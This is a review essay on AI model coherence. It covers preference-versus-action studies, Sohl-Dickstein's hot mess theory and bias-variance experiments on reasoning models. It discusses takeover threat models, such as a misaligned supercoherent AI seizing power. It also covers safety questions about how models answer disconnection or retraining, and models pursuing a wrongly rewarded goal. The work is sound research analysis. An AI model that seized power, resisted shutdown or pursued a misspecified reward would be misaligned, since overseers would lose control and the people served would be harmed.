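Preferences had much less effect on the quality of work. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. On harder tasks that required tools, the team found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

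Zhou and Ackerman ran a larger test of effort. They told each of seven models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese. Other language models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

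The models could do better work when explicitly asked for effort, and the versions they wrote after such a request won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with versions written without one. Consequences sometimes mattered too. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence. The null result is therefore good evidence that a high fitted utility doesn't by itself make a model try harder. It is weaker evidence that preferences never guide action, because most of the outcomes on offer were lives saved, and a conscientious writer might work equally hard for any of them.

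Preferences may have more influence when the task leaves room for discretion. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate leisure activities, then, in a separate conversation, to choose randomly between two of them for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick activities they had rated higher. Popular activities might come to mind more readily in both conversations, so the correlation doesn't prove that the ratings caused the choices. In an exploratory experiment from the same paper, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but the tasks differ too much to tell why.

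### Does agreement increase with scale?

Only the utility maximization score directly suggests that the link between stated preferences and actions strengthens with scale and capability, and that score compares two kinds of hypothetical answer. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models choose more consistently, but consistent choices need not match stated preferences. Slama and colleagues didn't name their models, so readers can't rank them by capability, and they left the effect of scale to future research. Tagliabue and Dung tested three models, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger Opus 4 followed its stated interests more steadily than Sonnet 4 when coins were involved, but less strongly when they weren't.

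Even a clear rise in agreement between statements and actions could come from less noise, which can also raise the correlation between two models' utilities. Researchers would need to repeat both measurements on every model to correct for this.

A decisive test would use models of several sizes from one family, trained in the same way. It would estimate their utilities in one set of conversations and observe their choices in another, with software that actually carried out each choice. It would also vary how much a model had to give up to get its preferred option, measured in something the models already work for. Coins are poorly suited to this, but success at the user's task might work well. For example, the hospital's system could choose between a supplier it had rated highly and one that met more of the buyer's requirements. The researchers would increase the number of requirements the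 preferred supplier failed to meet until the system switched, and check that the system understood what it was giving up. If the utilities guide its actions, the system should tolerate more unmet requirements from suppliers it had rated further above the alternative. Comparing model sizes would show whether that relationship strengthens with scale.

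## The survey and the theory behind the opposite prediction

Most of the preference experiments found more consistent choices in more capable models. Two years before Mazeika and colleagues released theirs, Sohl-Dickstein had predicted the opposite trend: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. It concerns an agent's behavior rather than its stated preferences, so both trends could hold for the same models. He supported it with a small survey and some general observations about complex systems, which he and his co-authors developed further in 2026.

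### Supercoherence

Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a well-known argument about AI risk. In this argument, developers build a system far more intelligent than people, and it becomes extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal its training gave it. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, the system may take extreme steps such as seizing power, because power helps with almost any goal. In the standard example, a company tells an AI to maximize paperclip production, and the AI covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

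The argument requires a system that is both intelligent and supercoherent, Sohl-Dickstein's term for pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or human institution does. He doubted that supercoherence comes with intelligence. People are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that a small change to the prompt or the random seed could alter. They were hardly ever pursuing a clear alternative goal.

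He described supercoherence as an unstated assumption, but other writers had given reasons to expect something like it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed three as part of the case she then criticized: goal-directed systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and the pressures described in "coherence arguments" may make a partly goal-directed system more goal-directed. One such argument is the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences keeps losing money and so has a reason to make them consistent. Grace (2021) had defended the third reason against critics in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

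Sohl-Dickstein answered the second reason by arguing that training towards a well-defined objective doesn't guarantee coherent behaviour. People use models for tasks quite unlike the ones in training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the objective itself usually shifts during training.

### Fourteen people and sixty entities

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in machine learning, neuroscience or both. Four of them each wrote a list: well-known AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (That makes 15 roles, because the person who listed the organisms also ranked intelligence. Hägele and colleagues, who republished the results,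 count 15 subjects.)

The instructions for ranking intelligence said the question was about capability and "explicitly not about competence", so raters were to ignore how well an entity used its intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein worded the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous. It asked how well the entity's behaviour could "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and "To what degree is the entity not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?" For AI models, raters were to consider behaviour in use, not during training.

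To avoid leading the raters, he didn't tell them his hypothesis, used their lists instead of choosing examples himself, and shuffled the starting order for each person. Each rater ranked only one quality, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other.

When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks, the entities one group considered more intelligent were the ones the other group considered less coherent. The pattern held for living creatures (people included), institutions and AI models. However, raters judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He suggested that evolution may explain the difference, because extra intelligence lasts only if it helps a creature survive and reproduce.

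### What the raters may have been ranking

A simple system is easier to describe with one goal. Keeping the room at 20 degrees accounts for nearly everything a thermostat does. A person's behaviour takes far longer to summarize, even if every part of it serves a sensible purpose. Raters who judged an entity by how well a single utility function would explain it may therefore have been ranking simplicity. Sohl-Dickstein raised a version of this problem himself, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but that people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

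A simple system's apparent goal can also disappear in an unfamiliar setting. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat keeps the heating on but does nothing about the window. A person who wanted a warm room would close it. A better measure of coherence might be whether an entity finds another way to the same result when circumstances change, and the person could easily score higher than the thermostat on that measure.

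The three versions of the question also differ in meaning. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the first two suggest an agent with one narrow aim, whereas the third is about parts that work against each other. A town can run buses, a swimming pool and a library without these aims conflicting, but it undermines itself if it resurfaces each road and digs it up a month later for new pipes. Raters had to give each entity a single rank, and they may have weighed the two ideas differently.

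The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the question in different ways. He pointed out that the trends were larger than the error bars, which reflect disagreement between raters. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If all six tended to confuse coherence with simplicity, the average would contain the same error, and a larger sample of similar people wouldn't remove it.

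Part of the pattern could also come from how the lists were chosen, as one reader of the essay noticed. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated among companies, and equal numbers are intelligent and coherent, only intelligent, only coherent, or neither. Companies that are neither rarely become well known, so nobody lists them. Among the rest, half of the intelligent companies are coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones. Intelligence then seems to reduce coherence even though it has no effect. This could apply to famous institutions, people and AI models, but is unlikely to apply to ants and oak trees.

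Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot whose results were "suggestive rather than definitive". He proposed replacing opinions with measurements, such as the share of an institution's money or staff time spent on activities that don't serve its mission. That would avoid several of these problems, though someone would still have to judge which activities serve the mission, for example whether a charity's fundraising does.

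### Disorderly but effective

Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show that more intelligent systems are less able to get what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A small clinic with a capability of 10 and a coherent share of 90 per cent scores 9. A hospital group with a capability of 100 that wastes 70 per cent of its effort on internal conflict scores 30, and it will probably outbid the clinic for a scarce ventilator.

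Forum critics pointed out that people are less predictable than amoebas but kill millions of them whenever they clean a kitchen, often without intending to. A commenter on the "Hot Mess" critique gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is far more capable. Several readers added that AI could be dangerous with only a human level of coherence, so doubts about supercoherence don't remove the risk.

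The survey can't show how the two factors trade off, because its raters had to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Developers and their customers care about this effectiveness, since they have little use for a highly intelligent system that can't finish a job. The systems that reach the market may therefore be much more coherent than a typical system of the same intelligence.

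Sohl-Dickstein originally concluded that people should worry less about catastrophe from slightly wrong goals. In his 2026 replies to critics, he defended the narrower claim that bad behaviour is easier to live with when it differs between copies of a model and changes over time than when all copies share it, although it could still do harm. He also wrote that he expects smarter models to act more like optimizers, systems that steer towards a particular outcome. Under the 2023 theory, behaviour as a whole becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. The later question is what a model's remaining failures look like, and these could become more erratic even if the model became more coherent overall.

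### How rare are optimizers?

The first theoretical argument in the 2026 paper begins with dynamical systems, whose next state depends on their current one. A language model is an example, since each new token depends on the text so far. Hägele and colleagues write that systems that optimize a fixed loss, a number to be made small, have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means roughly that a dynamical system picked at random would have no chance of optimizing a fixed loss.

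A marker sliding across a table shows why this might be so. Suppose its position is x to the right of the centre and y above it, and its speed depends on its position:

speed to the right = a × x + b × y

speed upwards = c × x + d × y

The marker follows the steepest path down a fixed landscape only if b and c are exactly equal. If someone picks the four numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability that b equals c is zero.

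The result depends on a strict definition, though. Under a looser one, the marker only has to get closer to the centre at every moment. With a and d at −1, b at 0.5 and c at −0.5, it spirals inwards and meets that condition, and it still does after small changes to all four numbers, so such systems are not infinitely rare. They do become rarer as the number of directions grows, because the marker's displacement in each direction must push it back towards the centre. If each of those effects is equally likely to push inwards or outwards, fewer than one random system in a thousand will qualify when there are ten directions. This is closer to a second version of the argument, in which Hägele and colleagues write that the number of constraints often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

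However, the "Hot Mess" critique quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. By the same reasoning, language models should not be able to write sentences. Training searches for useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random, so we can infer little about what it will find from the share of all possible systems that behave usefully.

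Sohl-Dickstein agreed with this reply and said his point was that almost every property developers want, including optimizing, takes hard work. But that makes the argument much weaker as a forecast, because pursuing the right goal is also a rare property, and we can't tell from rarity alone which of the two a model will acquire first.

### Small errors over many steps

The second argument is that variation builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose a woman is trying to walk straight across a field in fog. With each step, chance moves her 10 centimetres left or right, and one of her shoes pulls her 1 centimetre to the right. If the chance movements are independent, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. The pull is always in the same direction, so the square of the total pull grows with the square of the number of steps.

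| Steps | Variance (cm²) | Squared bias (cm²) | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1% |

Her path becomes less predictable as she walks, which is consistent with the argument. But error-incoherence, the share of the error due to scatter, falls almost to zero (last column). This share can rise with task length only if systematic errors build up more slowly than random ones, perhaps because the systematic errors point in different directions at different steps and partly cancel. The accumulation of errors therefore explains why long tasks produce more scattered results, but not why scatter would make up a larger part of the error.

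Now suppose a row of posts marks the line, and at each step the walker moves back towards it by a tenth of her distance from it. Her average deviation then settles at 10 centimetres, instead of reaching 100 metres after 10,000 steps, and her variance settles at about 526 square centimetres.

Hägele and colleagues doubt that AI systems can always do this, because many actions are irreversible. The hospital's purchasing system can't recall gloves that the wards have already used, but it can often compensate by ordering fewer next month. The argument is strongest for single actions whose harm can't be offset later, such as giving a wrong dose of a dangerous drug.

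### Training for long tasks

Training a model to succeed at long tasks should also teach it to correct its errors, even if the developer rewards only finished work. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time if any error is fatal. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 steps, the same repair rate raises its success rate from 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent.

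Commenters on the "Hot Mess" critique thought this made the theory implausible from the start, because AI companies compete to build models that can complete longer tasks. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the related prediction that a model with tangled internal workings will be inefficient and sometimes self-defeating, so untangling them will also make the model more capable. *Simple versus Short* suggests that error correction might arise even without a specific reward for it. In one mathematical setting, it finds that the preference for simple solutions in Bayesian statistics includes a preference for solutions that correct errors as they run. This result may not carry over to the training of large models.

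Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but make no meaningful effort to change how those errors split between bias and variance. Reducing the total can still change the split if one is easier to remove than the other.

An agent that corrects its errors can also pursue a wrong goal more reliably. Suppose someone has planted the posts a metre to the right of the intended line. The woman still follows them closely, so her variance stays at 526, but she now walks 110 centimetres to the right on average. Variance makes up only 4 per cent of her error, compared with 84 per cent when the posts were in the right place. Success at long tasks therefore doesn't determine whether the remaining failures are systematic or scattered. They will tend to be systematic if a model learns to carry out plans reliably before it learns the right goal, and scattered if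 it learns the goal first.

The critique linked to an article as evidence that models may learn to optimize more easily than they learn other properties. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the article describes only the end of training, when a model with no remaining loss would be a perfect optimizer and match its training goal perfectly. The article doesn't show which property develops first. His side hasn't established the order by theory either, since Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the mechanisms behind their results. They did train small networks to imitate an optimizer, partly to see which property develops faster.

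Both sides expect consistent failure in one case, when developers reward the wrong thing and a more capable model pursues it more accurately. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what people intended. They expect greater capability to shrink variance and the first kind of bias towards zero, so the second would dominate. For example, a purchasing system rewarded for low invoices would learn to choose the cheapest gloves every time, even if they tear.

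## Repeated-sampling experiments on errors

Theory doesn't settle whether a capable model's remaining failures will be scattered or systematic. Hägele and colleagues measured this by giving reasoning models the same tasks many times. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Measuring bias and variance in answers

An archer's misses are distances, but a multiple-choice answer is just a letter. To get a distance, the team turns each answer into a list of probabilities, one for each option. If A is the correct answer out of four, the ideal list is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that answers "B" has produced the list (0, 1, 0, 0). The Brier score is the squared distance between the two lists, which is 2 in this case. Its average splits in the same way as the archer's misses:

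average Brier score = (distance from the ideal list to the model's average list)² + average squared distance of the model's lists from that average

The table applies this to four imaginary models that answer the same question ten times each, when A is correct.

| Ten answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A six times, B four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
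| A six times, B twice, C and D once each | 0.22 | 0.58 | 73% |
| B four times, C and D three times each | 1.34 | 0.66 | 33% |

The last model spreads its answers widely, but two-thirds of its error counts as bias because it never picks A, the correct answer. If it guessed evenly among all four options, bias would make up 50 per cent of its error.

For a set of questions, the team sums squared bias and variance separately, then divides the total variance by the sum of both totals. Questions with large errors therefore count for more. If one model gave the first row's answers to one question and the second row's answers to another, its error-incoherence over both would be 17 per cent, rather than 30 per cent, the average of 0 and 60.

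This addition doesn't work for right-or-wrong scoring. Straying from its usual answer adds to a model's error if that answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, straying can only help or make no difference, so one would have to subtract the variance. Hägele and colleagues therefore report bias and variance for this kind of score but don't calculate error-incoherence from it.

Their main measure uses a different penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This also splits into two parts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

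average penalty = KL(ideal list, average list) + average of KL(average list, each list)

The average here is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent in one run and 20 per cent in the next, with the remaining probability on a single wrong option. Both kinds of average then give each option 50 per cent. The KL version gives a bias of 0.69 and a variance of 0.22, so error-incoherence is 24 per cent. The Brier version gives a bias of 0.50 and a variance of 0.18, so error-incoherence is 26 per cent.

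The two versions can differ much more when a model answers with a bare letter. A wrong letter gives the correct answer a probability of zero, which would make the penalty infinite, so the team adds a tiny number (10⁻¹²) to every probability. Each wrong letter then receives a penalty of about 28, and the geometric mean puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. For the model that answered A six times and B four times, error-incoherence is above 99 per cent with the KL version and 60 per cent with the Brier version. The team found similar trends with both versions, but levels measured with one can't be compared with levels measured with the other.

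For programming tasks, they use unit tests, which are automatic checks that a repaired program passes or fails. Suppose a task has four tests, and the model's repairs pass two of them in every run, fail the third in every run and pass the fourth in half of the runs. The third test contributes only bias, and the fourth contributes equal amounts of squared bias and variance. Averaged over the four tests, squared bias is 0.3125 and variance is 0.0625, so error-incoherence is 17 per cent. This measure counts each test passed, whereas the benchmark's official score counts only repairs that pass every test.

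### The models and tasks

The team did the research in the summer of 2025, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. They used four kinds of task:

- **GPQA**, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.
- **MMLU**, from which they took 100 questions in each subject, 5,700 in all.
- **SWE-bench Verified**, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must repair.
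- **Safety questions** that ask a model about itself, for example how it would respond to being disconnected or having its training objective changed.

On GPQA and MMLU, the models answered each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples. On the safety questions and software problems, the team repeated the same prompt thirty times. To check that thirty runs were enough, they collected 100 answers per GPQA question from o3-mini. The average bias and variance across all questions stabilized at about thirty answers, but the figures for single questions did not, so the results describe groups of questions better than individual ones.

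Asking for only a letter can make a model look more erratic than it is. A model that thinks A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and B 40 per cent might answer "A" in six runs and "B" in four, which gives an error-incoherence of 60 per cent. If it could state those probabilities, it would give the same answer every time and score 0. The team therefore also asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for each option, and used this format for their main results. The models followed the format in more than 98 per cent of answers. The trends were similar in both formats, so having to choose one letter doesn't explain them.

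On the software problems, the models worked in a loop, writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command. A run ended after at most 250 messages or one hour, and the team counted a run that reached either limit as having changed nothing. This rule could create some variance in the longest runs, because a program that was nearly repaired when the run was cut off would score the same as an untouched one.

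The safety questions have no factual answer, so the team measured bias relative to the answer the benchmark labels as safe. They also removed the answer options and let models reply freely. To measure how much these replies varied, they used another model to map each one to a point, with similar texts close together, and calculated how widely the points were spread.

### Longer attempts

Error-incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. On GPQA, models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest. Bias and variance were both higher on those questions, but variance rose faster. On SWE-bench Verified, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a model took, more steeply for some models than for others. The trend was similar when the team counted output tokens or reasoning tokens instead. Hägele and colleagues call the dominance of variance on long tasks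 their "most robust finding".

The safety questions are weaker evidence for it. The published charts of the multiple-choice results leave out the sets of questions that had no noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more uniform than it was. The charts for free replies include every set, and replies generally varied more when models reasoned for longer, with a few exceptions. But these charts show how much the replies varied, not variance's share of the error. In one example, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt, but the team chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

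Comparing different questions can't separate length from difficulty. Models from different developers tended to reason longer about the same questions, which suggests that those questions are harder for models in general. (The difficulty ratings that people gave to GPQA questions hardly predicted how long models would reason about them.)

To hold difficulty constant, the team split the runs on each question at their median length. If a model's 30 attempts at a chemistry question had a median of 5,000 tokens, for example, they would compare the 15 attempts below 5,000 tokens with the 15 above. On SWE-bench Verified, they split the runs at the median number of actions instead. The longer and shorter halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Fifteen runs give a rougher estimate than 30, but this affects both halves equally and shouldn't create a gap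 between them.

The split removes differences in difficulty between questions, so it is the study's best evidence that length itself matters. It doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes the scatter, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the gap.

### Larger models

The results for model size were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Other sizes of Qwen3 also tended to reason longer about the questions that took this model longer, and got more of them wrong, so the groups roughly rank the questions by difficulty.

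Larger models were more accurate overall. On the easiest questions, their error-incoherence was also lower, so bias made up a larger share of the little error that remained. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the team describes this trend as noisy.

Variance accounts for the difference between easy and hard questions. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, while a larger one has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.24. Total error falls from 0.60 to 0.39, but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 62 per cent. A hospital that switched its purchasing to the larger model would get fewer bad orders and fewer erratic ones, but a greater share of the bad orders would be erratic.

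The Qwen3 models showed the same pattern on GPQA. The team also tested two other families of open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. On GPQA, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

The extra families are useful, but the comparison with Qwen3 is imperfect. Neither Gemma 3 nor Llama 3 is a reasoning model, so the team had to instruct them to work step by step. On GPQA, both copied the worked examples, which contained no reasoning, so the team removed the examples for these two families. Both also sometimes gave answers the software couldn't read. Each of these was scored as assigning equal probability to every option, which affected the KL and Brier versions differently.

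Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. In a statistical model fitted to the Qwen3 results with both as predictors, length had a much stronger effect on both GPQA and MMLU. Reasoning length varied little with model size, so it wasn't simply a proxy for size. But length is a proxy for difficulty here, because the fit uses the groups of questions rather than the split at the median.

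### Reasoning budgets and averaged answers

The team also varied the thinking budget, from low to high for OpenAI's models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets made every model more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4.

This is compatible with the finding that longer attempts are more erratic. A bigger budget changes the conditions for every run, whereas the median split compares runs under the same conditions. Similarly, giving everyone in an exam an extra hour can improve their answers, even if the people who take longest under any given time limit tend to be the ones who are struggling. The gap between long and short runs was much larger than the improvement from a bigger budget.

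Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because models have more opportunity to correct their mistakes, but the developers haven't published how the settings work. The team looked for signs of self-correction in Qwen3's reasoning by counting how often it wrote "Wait". The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, while on MMLU, reasoning that contained "Wait" more often was more erratic. A model might write "Wait" more often because it is already confused, so the count is a poor test of whether self-correction works.

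Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. If answers are independent, the average of E of them has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/E of the variance. To test this, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They formed ten non-overlapping groups, averaged the probabilities within each group, and measured how much the ten averages differed. For groups of up to 32 answers, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias didn't change.

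For the imaginary model that answered A six times and B four times, averaging four answers at a time would reduce variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 60 to 27 per cent. Averaging 32 would bring error-incoherence below 5 per cent, but the squared bias would still be 0.32. The result follows from the mathematics of independent samples, so it is better evidence that the measure works as intended than evidence about o4-mini. Averaging is also of limited use for agents whose actions are irreversible. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce variance too, but didn't test any on tasks that involve actions.

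### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

Large models differ in many ways besides size, and nobody knows exactly what goal their training gave them. The team therefore built a simpler experiment with a known goal. They trained small networks of the same general type as language models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

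The surface has the formula

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position described by four numbers and b is the lowest point. In two dimensions it would look like a stretched bowl. The matrix A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction, and the team made its steepest direction 50 times as sharply curved as its shallowest. From any position, the optimizer moves a distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent, then calculates the direction again.

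The team generated 20,000 of these paths, each 4,096 steps long, from random starting points around the minimum. They wrote every position and step as a string of signs and digits, and kept a tenth of the paths for testing. They trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, one digit at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. In the final test, each network started from 4,096 points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps, so a bad step could take it to positions unlike any in its training data.

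Larger networks predicted the digits better and followed the correct path for longer. Their final positions had both lower bias and lower variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also rose along the path in networks of every size. In the smaller ones, it levelled off at a lower value once they could no longer follow the path and stopped. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

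However, variance has a different meaning in this experiment. The networks always chose their most likely digit, so a network would take the same path every time it started from the same point. All the variation comes from the different starting points. The bias is the distance from the minimum to the average of the final positions, and the variance is how widely those positions are spread around their average.

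A completely predictable network could therefore have an error that is all variance. If a network always stops halfway between its starting point and the minimum, and the starting points are spread evenly around the minimum, its final positions average out to the minimum. Its bias is then zero, even though it makes the same kind of mistake from every starting point. A network that never moved would also have zero bias.

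The experiment shows that small networks can head in roughly the right direction before they can reach the target from every starting point. That supports the idea that learning a goal and learning to pursue it well can happen at different rates. But the experiment doesn't test whether larger networks are more erratic when they repeat a task, which the experiments with language models measure. That test would be easy to add by sampling the digits at random and running each network many times from the same starting point.

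### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the language-model experiments using 2026 models. Several benchmarks include repeated runs of newer models on the same tasks, but they use fewer runs and don't divide the error into bias and variance.

Repeated-sampling experiments show that models' results still vary between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave different results from run to run. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 simulated aircraft-emergency tasks three times. In 31 per cent of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed.

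*AeroCopilotBench* checked whether models that left out a step in a failed run had carried out that step in either of their other two runs. Ten of the twelve models had done so for more than half of their omitted steps. Those failures look more like lapses than a fixed misunderstanding of the procedure, although a model that performs a step in only one of three runs may not have learned it well.

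The most capable models differ considerably in how much their results vary across repeated attempts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task, with partial credit for incomplete work. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
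| Tasks with full credit in at least one run | 36 | 47 |
| Typical spread within a task (standard deviation) | 7.3 points | 13.6 points |

The two models earned full credit about equally often, but Astra's results varied much less. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, had the largest spread within tasks, at 16.9 points, yet its score for the whole benchmark varied by only 0.4 points because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model will behave the same way when it repeats a task.

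These spreads alone don't determine what share of the error is variance, because that also depends on how far a model's average score falls below the maximum. For example, if Opus 5.5 averaged 60 points out of 100 on some task with a spread of 13.6, its squared bias would be 1,600 and its variance about 185, so its error-incoherence would be 10 per cent. With Astra's spread, it would be 3 per cent. When a model consistently fails to finish the work, even considerable scatter can be a small part of its error.

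Low scatter can also mean consistent failure. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents try to reconstruct a circuit by experimenting on its pins, ran each of 18 tasks twice. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored about the same on both runs, but only because they scored close to zero each time. Making a task easier doesn't always make a model more consistent. Guidance about the circuit's function reduced the average gap between runs from 15.4 to 11.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and from 16.0 to 7.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, but widened it for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

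*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) varied task length directly, using older models. The table shows the average success rate on tasks that involve acting in a physical setting, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task length | GPT-5 variants | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% ± 6.4 | 96.3% ± 6.4 |
| Second | 40.7% ± 17.0 | 25.9% ± 6.4 |
| Third | 25.9% ± 23.1 | 11.1% ± 11.1 |
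| Longest | 7.4% ± 6.4 | 3.7% ± 6.4 |

The spread was largest at intermediate lengths and shrank again on the longest tasks, where both models nearly always failed. Under pass/fail scoring, variance could make up at most 7.4 per cent of the GPT-5 variants' error at the longest setting, because nearly every run gets the same score. This doesn't fit the trend that Hägele and colleagues found. Partial credit might give a different result, since two failed runs can get different parts of a task right.

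Some newer studies find that wrong answers are often consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. Overall, models were right more often when they took similar actions in every run. On the hardest questions, however, the models answered wrongly in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently. The study defined the hardest questions as those the models answered correctly less than 40 per cent of the time, so mostly wrong answers were to be expected, but the result still shows that a model can fail consistently on a hard question.

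Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, present the most direct contrary evidence. They sampled 20 answers per question on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the most common answer to a question was wrong, the wrong answers tended to concentrate on one option, and on many of these questions they were all the same. This concentration was greater in larger models and in reasoning models.

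The selection of questions accounts for some of this, since a wrong answer can only be the most common one if many runs agree on it, but it doesn't explain why concentration increases with size. Concentration is also different from error-incoherence. If a model picks the correct answer in 9 runs out of 20 and the same wrong option in the other 11, its errors are perfectly concentrated by Shen and Yao's measure. Its error-incoherence under the Brier version is 45 per cent, because that measure also counts switching between the right answer and the wrong one. Larger models could therefore have both more concentrated wrong answers and higher error-incoherence.

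Shen and Yao also asked models for an immediate answer and then for one after full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong, it gave the same answer after reasoning 62 per cent of the time on MuSR, a set of puzzles based on stories, and 26 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro. Long reasoning can thus preserve an early mistake as well as introduce new variation, and how often it does each depends heavily on the task.

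*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides some support for the trend with size. It compared Qwen3 models with a stronger model one token at a time, measuring disagreement on each possible next token as the difference between the two models' log probabilities. The average squared disagreement is the sum of the squared mean disagreement, which serves as the bias term, and the variance. From the 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one, both terms shrank, but the variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31 to 49 per cent.

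This measure resembles error-incoherence mostly in its algebra. The variance is between possible tokens at one point in a text, not between repeated attempts, and the target is another model's probabilities instead of a correct answer. Variance's share of the total would also tend to rise in any model that came close to the reference model. When two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, the mean disagreement is about half its variance, so the squared mean is very small. With a variance of 0.1, the squared mean is only about 0.0025, and variance makes up 98 per cent of the total. The reference model here was Qwen3 32B, which a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family should resemble more closely than a smaller one does.

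Chakrabarti also measured how factual errors build up within a single long answer. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63 per cent at the start of an answer to about 72 per cent at the end, a relative increase of 14 per cent. The largest model's rate rose from 11 per cent to about 28 per cent, a relative increase of 153 per cent. The largest model therefore deteriorated more, but its rate was still lower at the end.

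## What the share of variance in error can show

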